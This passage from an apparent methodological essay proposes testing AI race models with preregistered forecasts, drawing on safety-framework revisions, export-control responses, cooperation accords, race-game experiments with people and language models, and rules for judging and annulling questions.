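Now suppose that A reacts when its safety level falls by at least 10 percent of its previous value. Going from four developers to five always cuts the level by 20 percent, so every draw meets the threshold. The chance that A weakens its framework after a fifth developer joins rises from 25 to 55 percent, and the overall forecast rises from 14.5 to 23.5 percent. Keeping the original rule and doubling the chance of a fifth developer to 60 percent would raise the forecast only to 19 percent.

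Neither rule is clearly right. The absolute rule is met mostly in draws where safety starts high, so it assigns developers in mild races a higher probability of weakening their frameworks than developers in fierce races, who have little safety left to cut. The proportional rule treats a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 the same as a fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

The result also depends on what developers are assumed to know. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information version because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores, so the version with public capabilities may fit better. In that version, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. If A is the leader, averaging over possible leads gives a fall of at most about 0.065 when a fifth developer joins, which always meets the proportional rule but never the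 absolute one.

| | Safety falls by at least 0.1 | Safety falls by at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 14.5 percent | 23.5 percent |
| All capabilities are public | 10 percent | 23.5 percent |

The same theory, with the same parameter ranges, can therefore give probabilities from 10 to 23.5 percent. In the top right case, all four original developers also cut safety together by the same amount. This makes it much more likely that several frameworks are weakened in the same year than if each developer acted for its own reasons.

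In other race models, adding a rival can reduce the risk. In Polborn's model, the least restrictive player alone determines the risk of catastrophe, and players loosen their restrictions to improve their odds of winning. The incentive to do so is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² for *N* players, which is 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five. When the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, an extra rival therefore makes players less reckless, and they are most reckless when there are only two. Armstrong and colleagues find something similar when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

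Gan finds the opposite, that more labs make each lab race harder, provided the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. Polborn also worked on a later model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, the model's central trade-off is that resources spent on speed cannot go to safety. Gan reports that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources toward speed in that model. So after a fifth developer joins, some race models would raise the chance of a weakened framework at developer A above the background 10 percent, and others would keep it at 10 percent or lower it.

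### Does the leader or the laggard cut safety first?

Asking who moves first might distinguish between models better than asking whether anyone moves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always goes at full speed, while the leader stops once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In their racing equilibrium, both go at full speed.

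*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that in a race between states, a laggard will gamble on a risky technology if the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is not too far behind. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) likewise notes that a state may concede when it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the players always end up with the same restrictions. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens too.

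These results need a further assumption before they can yield forecasts about safety frameworks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower goes at full speed but adds no danger until it catches up, because the risk depends on the more capable firm. To forecast that the follower will weaken its framework, one has to assume that going faster requires fewer tests or weaker safeguards.

The choice of link can determine which developer is predicted to weaken its framework. In the version where teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). With five teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers safety levels from *x*/3 to *x*/4. A leader with *x* = 1.5 goes from 0.50 to 0.375, and a laggard with *x* = 0.6 goes from 0.20 to 0.15. If developers weaken their frameworks when safety falls by at least 0.1, only the leader does so. If they do it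 when safety drops below 0.2, only the laggard does. Under a proportional rule, either both do or neither does, since both have cut safety by a quarter.

A usable forecast would therefore fix the link and the ranking in advance. An example is "If exactly one of these five developers weakens its framework in 2027, it will be one of the two that ranked lowest on January 1." If all five were equally likely to do so, the chance would be 40 percent. The figure should be higher under a model in which laggards cut safety and lower under one in which a threatened leader does. The ranking must predate the forecast period because cutting safety may itself move a developer up.

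### Two experiments with race games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online to play a version of the race game by Han and colleagues. Each player represented a company and chose every round between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

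Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 40 percent risk of a setback.

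The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time under each of the higher maximums. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, after behaviour in the first sessions differed from their original model's predictions.

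The finding in the title comes from exploratory analyses, in which the clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the estimates imply that the chance of choosing Unsafe rises to about 65 percent after the rival plays Unsafe. Position had a weaker effect. If both had just played Safe, being one step behind would raise the same player's chance from 50 percent to about 57 percent. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.11).

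The estimated effect of position changes sign after a player's own Unsafe choice, so that being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler analyses that give position a single effect across all situations show the same association, but it is not significant at the 5 percent level. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than the data support. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution against reading the estimates as causal effects.

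The experiment also shows how far off a model's numbers can be when they are used directly as forecasts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model and reports that, at its main reference setting, it predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent for the three levels of risk. The last figure is 54 points too low. The model came much closer once Fernández Domingos and Han chose a setting in which players hardly favour successful strategies and often switch at random. This is accommodation, meaning that the model was fitted to known results, and much of the improvement comes from adding noise.

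In an August 2026 paper, Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent and the human players at 56 percent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came close to the human average. Most of the others played in less varied ways than people did. The researchers used an algorithm to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two.

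They also ran races with three to five players. With a plain prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which is consistent with the falling-behind account. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely depended on position. Unsafe choices did not increase steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe share was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, although the payoffs and the prompt also changed with the number of players.

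Neither study gives a probability for a real company. In both, the setback could only hit a winner, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without worrying about it. A company that trails in AI is still at risk if the danger is a catastrophe that would affect everyone, or if it can be sued for harm caused by its own products. The human players also decided alone, within minutes and for a few pounds, whereas a change to a safety framework goes through executives and lawyers and becomes public.

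It is also unclear whether the language models were playing the game at all. Pham and colleagues separately found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven, and larger models may do better. But in the models they tested for prompt effects, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, so the prompt's wording largely determines the result.

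The experiments are more useful as a source of questions. The imitation result suggests one that could resolve quickly: if one of five developers weakens its framework in the first half of 2027, will another do so in the second half? Polborn's model also gives reason to expect imitation, because its players match the loosest rival.

### Direction, condition or full probability

A modeller can publish a forecast in three forms, here with the numbers from the worked example under the absolute linking rule.

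| Form | Example | When someone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | If a fifth developer joins, A is more likely to weaken its framework | Only over many similar cases |
| Conditional | If a fifth developer joins by June 30, 2027, there is a 25 percent chance that A weakens its framework by December 31 | Only if a fifth developer joins |
| Full probability | There is a 14.5 percent chance that A weakens its framework by December 31, 2027 | Whatever happens |

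A forecast of direction alone is the easiest to derive, since it needs no parameter ranges, and it avoids false precision. But if A keeps its framework intact, a modeller can still say that the chance of a change rose and the change just didn't happen. A record of such forecasts means little until it covers many cases, since coin tosses would call at least eight directions out of ten correctly about 5 percent of the time. Directional forecasts also cannot separate two models that agree on the sign of an effect but disagree on its size.

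The conditional form is closest to what the theory claims. In the example, the fifth developer raises the chance from 10 to 25 percent, a much larger difference than the one between 10 and 14.5. But there is a 70 percent chance that the condition is never met, in which case the forecast can't be scored. Tan's claim that a warning shot would not slow the race is an extreme case, because it can be tested only after a serious but survivable disaster. Forecasts conditioned on frequent events, such as a rival releasing a more capable model, are more likely to be scored.

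The model adds a fifth developer and holds everything else fixed, but in reality a new developer may join because investors expect the race to intensify. That expectation could also lead A to weaken its framework. The conditional forecast might then come true for a reason that has little to do with the number of rivals.

A tournament would normally ask for a full probability because it always resolves. But a full probability mixes the race theory with guesses about whether another developer will join and about unrelated causes. If nobody joins, the outcome tests only the 10 percent background figure, which did not come from the race model. One remedy is to publish the parts alongside the total: 30 percent for a fifth developer joining, 25 percent for a weakened framework if one does, and 10 percent if none does. The entry forecast can then be scored separately, and only the 25 percent figure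 counts for or against the race model.

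## Choosing events and writing the rules for resolving them

The question in the worked example was whether developer A would weaken its safety framework. Resolving it depends on agreement about what counts as weakening, and careful readers of the same policy disagree. A registered question therefore needs detailed resolution criteria. It also needs to be about an event to which the race models assign different probabilities, because an event that is nearly certain under every model can't help distinguish between them.

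Revisions of safety frameworks, Chinese responses to American export controls, and announcements of cooperation on safety are good events to forecast. They recur and leave public records, and forecasters can derive predictions about each from race models.

### Revisions of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the easiest to track because it ends with a changelog covering all nine versions. The ninth, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a web page last updated on December 2.

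"Will Anthropic revise its policy within a year?" is a poor question, partly because the base rate is close to 100 percent. The longest gap between versions was 392 days, from September 2023 to October 2024, and the next longest was 286, so the answer would have been yes for anyone who asked between mid-October 2023 and early December 2025. A model in which competition erodes safety would predict a revision, and so would one in which developers tighten their rules as the danger grows. Asking about a single quarter would make the answer less certain, since Anthropic revised the policy in six of the twelve quarters from October 2023 to September 2026, but a stricter policy and a looser one would still count as the same event.

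The dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 24, 2026) shows how hard it can be to judge whether a change strengthens or weakens a policy. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language and moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop states from stealing a model, from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning could come from a race model. If one developer paused while others carried on, the company argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

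The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. It kept its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match a rival's better ones where the cost was comparable. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a gain in transparency and accountability. Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first, but the reports and the roadmap made them more positive. They point out that the old commitment allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

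A harsher critic could accept this whole list of changes and still conclude that the policy became weaker overall. The disagreement is about how much a promise is worth if the company might not keep it, and judges shouldn't have to settle that. A coding rule can ask them for less, by taking one commitment at a time:

- A commitment is a clause that obliges the company to do something or to refrain from it. Goals, recommendations and permissions are not commitments.
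- A commitment becomes weaker if the company removes it, turns it into a goal or recommendation, adds an exception, narrows the threats it covers or makes its trigger harder to reach. The opposite changes make it stronger.
- A gain on one commitment does not cancel a loss on another.
- The company's own description of a change as minor has no weight.

The table shows one way to apply this rule to the eight revisions. "Both" means that some commitments in the group became stronger and others weaker.

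| Version | Took effect | Stopping or delaying | Required safeguards | Danger thresholds | Testing, reports and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Weaker | Weaker | Both | Both |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | – | – | Stronger | Both |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | – | Weaker | – | – |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Weaker | Weaker | Both | Both |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | – | – | Unclear | – |
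| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | – | – | – | Stronger |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | – | – | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | – | – | Weaker | Both |

Some of these entries are easy. Version 2.0 extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six and introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards. Version 2.2 stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, but it also required the company to disclose when it redacts the public version.

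Version 2.0 counts as weaker on stopping because it broadened the escape clause, which had previously covered only an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund mention this in a footnote, but Anthropic's changelog leaves it out, so judges need to compare the full texts. In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. The cell stays empty because this is only a permission.

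By this coding, five of the eight revisions weakened something. A question about any weakening is nearly the same as a question about any revision, because revising a long policy usually removes some detail. The first two columns are closer to what race models are about. Anthropic weakened a commitment in one of those columns in three of the twelve quarters, and in three of the six half-years, since January 2024, and the last half-year is nearly over. A forecaster with no theory might therefore give a 50 percent chance of another such weakening in the next half-year. That figure is rough because there are so few periods, and the pace has been uneven, with four of the eight revisions coming within five months of the rewrite.

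Other developers have revised their frameworks less often. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In its revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception counts as a weakening under the coding rule, and it came six months after Anthropic had broadened its own. The sequence is consistent with imitation, although both companies may have faced the same pressures. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments, and a model of imitation would also predict such weakening.

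A better question would be "Between January 1 and June 30, 2027, will Anthropic weaken a commitment in version 3.4 to delay development or deployment, or to maintain its current safeguards?" The criteria could be as follows:

- Three commitments count. Two are the promises to delay as needed, either when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. The third is the promise to maintain or improve the current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.
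- "Weaken" has the meaning given in the coding rule.
- Judges compare the new policy with an archived copy of version 3.4.
- The relevant date is the day the new text appears on Anthropic's website, even if it takes effect later.
- If one version weakens a commitment and a later one restores it, the answer is still yes.
- A replacement policy under another name counts as a new version. Withdrawing the policy without a replacement counts as weakening it.
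- Changes to Risk Reports, the Roadmap and other documents don't count.

The last rule matters because a company can remove a goal for a good reason. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal on testing safeguards that the company removed in October 2026 because it had met the goal almost three months early. A new date on the web page where Anthropic logs policy versions also doesn't necessarily mean a new version, because the company posts other news there, such as a new procedure for staff to report violations.

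A company can also change its conduct without changing its framework. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, version 3.4 of its framework was still in force. A forecaster who had predicted more caution would have been right about the company but received no credit on a question about the policy. A race model that predicts how developers behave needs some questions about releases as well as documents.

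### Chinese responses to export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the rules, and China's Ministry of Commerce announces most of the countermeasures. The table lists five major packages of US rules through the end of 2025 and a formal Chinese step that followed each.

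| American measure | Chinese step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, October 7, 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization, December 12, 2022 | 66 days |
| Tighter chip rules, October 17, 2023 | Export permits for graphite, October 20, 2023 | 3 days |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 additions to a trade blacklist, December 2, 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 3, 2024 | 1 day |
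| Worldwide licensing of AI chips, January 13, 2025 | Export permits for tungsten and four other metals, February 4, 2025 | 22 days |
| Extension of the blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | Broad controls on rare earths, October 9, 2025 | 10 days |

How often China responded depends on what counts as a response. If any formal step within 90 days counts, the rate is five out of five. If only a new export restriction within 30 days counts, it is four out of five, because the 2022 complaint is excluded. The February 2025 restriction is also doubtful, since China announced it the day new American tariffs took effect and was probably responding to those. Without it, the rate is three out of five. A rule that required China to name the American measure would also exclude the graphite permits, because Chinese officials said they weren't aimed at any particular country.

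The list is also too short and too selective to give a reliable base rate. It omits many smaller measures, which China may have ignored, and it contains nothing from 2026. Before registering a question, the organisers would need to list every American rule from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and then search the ministry's notices for the period after each one. They should finish the list before starting the search, because otherwise they will tend to remember the American measures that China answered.

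Recent diplomacy may have made the older record less relevant. A trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in November 2026, but in September they agreed to extend it by two months, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). While the truce holds, both sides have a reason to avoid new restrictions. If it lapses, both sides' suspended restrictions could return on the same day, which would look like one country imposing a measure and the other responding very quickly.

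"Will China retaliate against the next American export control?" is a poor question because it defines neither the measure nor the retaliation and has no deadline. A better one is "If the United States adopts a new general export control on AI chips between January 1 and June 30, 2027, will China adopt a new export restriction within 30 days?" It could use these criteria:

- The American measure is the first rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security in that period that adds or widens a general restriction on supplying Chinese companies with advanced chips, memory for them or chipmaking equipment. Letters to single companies and the blacklisting of individual firms don't count.
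- The Chinese response is a notice on the Ministry of Commerce's website that newly bans exports of a material, product or technology, or newly requires permits for them. It must apply to the United States or to all countries. Statements, tariffs, investigations and complaints to the World Trade Organization don't count.
- The 30 days begin when the American rule becomes public, and the Chinese notice counts from the day of publication. Dates follow Beijing time.
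- China doesn't have to mention the American rule.
- The return of a suspended measure is neither a new control nor a response.
- If no American measure qualifies, the organisers annul the question.

Since these criteria rely on timing, they will count some coincidences. Suppose that the ministry issued six such notices a year at random, regardless of what the United States did. The chance of at least one in a given 30-day period would be

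1 − *e*^(−6 × 30/365),

or about 39 percent. A response rate of 60 percent would then be much less impressive than it sounds. The alternative is to let judges decide what motivated China, but governments seldom explain their motives fully, and judges who favour a theory of retaliation may find it everywhere.

The race models are less directly related to this question than to safety frameworks. The models of Roussel and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues are about whether states race or take risks with technology, and neither includes graphite. To connect them to this question, a modeller would need another assumption, for example that a state that sees itself in a close race also responds more quickly to trade measures.

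### Announcements of cooperation

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its most advanced models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess the controls, and put an independent board committee in charge of overseeing it all. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

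Counting the accord, at least three leading developers made a joint safety announcement in at least three of the 13 quarters from July 2023 to September 2026, or 23 percent. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and days later four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In May 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit. A fuller search might find more announcements. The count starts in a quarter that had two of them, which raises the rate a little.

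A poor question would have been "Will leading AI companies agree to cooperate on safety by the end of 2026?" It would have resolved as yes because of the accord, but almost every race model allows for such an agreement, since signing is easy and commits nobody to a slower pace. In Gan's model, for instance, the labs sign and keep racing. The six signatures also count as one event, since the leaders signed the same document on the same day.

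Race models differ more on what companies do after signing. Three of the accord's four layers are inside the companies, where outsiders can't see them, but an outside assessment can leave a public document. A better question is therefore "By September 29, 2027, will at least three of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI be the subject of a published outside assessment of their safety controls?" Nvidia is not on the list because it is mainly a chip company. The criteria might be:

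- The assessor publishes the report, or the company publishes it in full or with marked redactions. A company's own summary is not enough.
- The report covers at least one model that the company released after September 29, 2026, and states a conclusion about whether the controls work.
- The assessor meets the standard that Anthropic sets for reviewers of its Risk Reports, under which neither the organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in the company.
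- The report is public by the deadline. If a company states that a confidential audit took place, this doesn't count.

The question measures publicly visible compliance, so a company that complied with the accord through a private audit would still count as a no. There is no useful base rate yet, because the accord is the first agreement of its kind to call for all four layers. A cautious comparison forecast could start from how often companies kept similar commitments from 2023 and 2024, provided someone checks each commitment individually.

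Several events in the weeks around the accord show the gap between announcing something and doing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had proposed this earlier in the autumn and committed the company to it. The work has now reportedly started, but the evidence is still the company's word, so a resolution rule could require confirmation from the evaluators.

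Government commitments are harder to define precisely. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the next round of talks on AI's risks and benefits "will occur by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November 2026". An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. A November 20 meeting would have satisfied the Chinese text, but whether it satisfied the American one would be debatable, because "by November" could mean before the month begins or before it ends. A week after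 the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), whose headline seems to contradict the agreement.

Governments that agree to talk can take months to meet. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI, and officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. There should therefore be separate questions about whether two governments announce a channel, whether they open it by a set date and whether they use it after an incident. A model that predicts only symbolic cooperation should give a high probability to the announcement and a low one to the channel being used after an incident.

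### Terms that change their meaning

Many questions fail because a term that seemed clear at the time of writing turns out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's first policy used "ASL" (AI Safety Level) for both models and the safeguards around them. Version 2.0 restricted the term to safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and said it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require them.

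Suppose a forecaster had asked in early 2024 whether Anthropic would release an "ASL-3 model" by the end of 2025. Either answer could be defended under a correct reading of the policy. The case for yes is that Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the model. The case for no is that Anthropic had not found that the model crossed the threshold, and that under the newer definition no model could be ASL-3. The question should have asked either "Will Anthropic apply its ASL-3 safeguards to a released model?" or "Will Anthropic state that a model has crossed a threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards?"

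Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed even more often. The company added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, meant a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but warned that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's policy replaced both levels with a single threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Two later versions revised that definition. A question about whether Anthropic would declare AI R&D-4 crossed by the end of 2026 would therefore have referred to a threshold that the company dropped in February.

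The new threshold caused a different problem in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the first, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was somewhat uncertain. In the second, filed on November 10, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Version 3.4 covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, so it doesn't require any existing model to have caused one. But the questions "Will an Anthropic model reach the threshold by the end of 2026?" and "Will Anthropic reach the threshold by the end of 2026?" would have resolved differently.

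Governments also redefine words. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that most people in the field reserve for systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text quoted above uses "AI". A question from early 2026 about whether the two countries would open talks on superintelligence could now resolve as yes because the vocabulary changed.

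Even "pause" needs a definition, because a company can pause releases while rejecting a pause in development. Anthropic paused general releases in the same month Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. The first section's example, in which two developers announce a pause after an accident, would need to specify whether halting releases is enough, how long the halt must last and whether the companies may keep training new models.

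The safest approach is to describe the event without the developer's own terms, as in "releases no new model to the general public for at least 90 days". If a developer's term is unavoidable, the question should quote its definition and name the version, so that later changes don't alter the question. A company that adopts a new definition may stop reporting on the old one, so the criteria should also say what happens then. For example, judges could apply the old definition to the public evidence and annul the question if there is too little of it.

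### Judges, double coding and annulment

Some judgement will remain however carefully the organisers write the rules, as it did when Green's raters matched options to known outcomes. Neither the modellers nor people with a financial interest in the developers should act as judges. The judges should not see the forecasts until they have resolved the events, although this is difficult if the forecasts are well known.

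With double coding, two people apply the same rules separately and then compare their answers. The organisers can try this on past events before they register anything. For instance, two coders could fill in the 32 cells of the table of Anthropic's revisions without seeing each other's work. Suppose that each marks 12 cells as containing a weakening, and that they agree on 26 of the 32, or 81 percent. Some agreement would occur by luck. If the two had placed their marks at random, they would agree on a weakening in (12/32)² of the cells and on no weakening in (20/32)², which adds up to 53 percent. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

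κ = (0.81 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no natural cut-off, but a kappa of 0.6 would be a reason to review the six disputed cells and rewrite the rules that caused the disagreements. If the coders disagreed mainly about thresholds, the organisers could drop that group and keep the commitments the coders agreed on. This also makes it harder to write a rule around a single memorable case such as version 3.0.

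Once the contest is running, two judges should resolve each question independently and give their reasons in writing. If they disagree, a third can decide without knowing who took which side. The organisers should publish the split, because a two-to-one decision is less certain than a unanimous one, even if both count as a yes.

Annulment means removing a question from the contest for every forecaster. The criteria should list the grounds for annulment in advance, such as a condition that was never met, a source that disappeared without an archived copy or a company that ceased to exist. A question should not be annulled because the outcome surprised people or missed the "spirit" of the question. If a question is badly worded but its rules give a clear answer, that answer should stand.

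Strictness matters here because selective annulment can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a modeller gives an 80 percent chance to each of 20 events and 12 happen. The modeller was overconfident, since only 60 percent happened. Now suppose the modeller objects to the wording of five of the eight questions that went wrong, and the judges annul them. Twelve of the remaining 15 events happened, which is exactly 80 percent. Each objection might have been reasonable, but nobody examined the wording of the questions that went right. If the judges reconsider the wording of one question after its outcome is known, they should therefore apply the same test to all 20.

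## Registering the forecasts and choosing forecasts to compare them with

The organisers should freeze the items listed below before anyone knows the first outcome. If they only publish a list of probabilities in advance, a modeller whose forecasts fail can still revise the code, swap the linking assumption or propose another way of scoring, and each change may look reasonable on its own.

| What to freeze | What can go wrong otherwise |
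|---|---|
| Model code and version | The modeller "fixes" a feature of the code because it produced a bad forecast |
| Parameter ranges | The modeller narrows them until the model fits the outcome |
| Linking assumptions | A change of rule moves the worked example's forecast from 14.5 to 23.5 percent |
| Full question list | The modeller reports the successes and forgets the other questions |
| Probabilities | Forecasts drift towards the outcome as news arrives |
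| Scoring rule | An analyst picks the measure that suits a favoured model |
| Stopping rule | A supporter ends the contest while the favoured model is ahead |
| Treatment of annulled questions | Someone replaces them with questions that favour one side |

The code should include its random seed, the number from which a simulation generates its draws, so that others can rerun it and get the same probabilities. If the modeller later finds an error, they can enter a corrected version as a new forecast on questions that are still open, but the original stays in the ranking. A modeller who wants the forecast to respond to events, such as a fifth developer joining the race, can register conditional probabilities at the start.

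A stopping rule is easy to overlook, but without one a supporter can stop the contest when their model is ahead and announce a win. Suppose two models are equally good, so each has an even chance of doing better on any question. A given model will be ahead after 20 questions in 41 percent of contests, but it will be ahead at some point during those questions in 82 percent. Scoring questions as they resolve adds another bias, because a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens but can't resolve no until the deadline passes. If 30 of 100 events happen before a year-end deadline, 15 of them by the end of June, then all 15 questions resolved by July 1 will be yeses, which favors models that gave high probabilities.

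Forecasters sometimes score themselves early. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* graded ten forecasts for 2026 five months before the end of the year. The author did this after deciding that a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was wrong. On a closer look, that outcome was more ambiguous.

Some questions will have to be annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical rate on the forecasting platform Metaculus at about 8 percent. At that rate, a contest with 60 questions would lose about five. The paper estimates a rate of 4 percent for questions that its own AI system wrote, but the sample of 100 was too small to rule out a rate as high as Metaculus's. Of the three cases that needed annulment, one arose because a US government shutdown had stopped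 the collection of the data, and the other two because the named sources never published the figures. The simplest rule is not to replace annulled questions.

### Where to register

OSF, a research platform run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, is the easiest place to register a complete set of forecasts. It archives a researcher's answers and files in a "timestamped, immutable registration", according to the Center's *OSF Registries Improve Transparency and Rigor of Research*. *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's* explains that OSF approves the submission automatically after 48 hours if the researcher doesn't do so first. No moderator reviews it, so the modeller controls all of the wording but gets no outside check on whether the questions are good.

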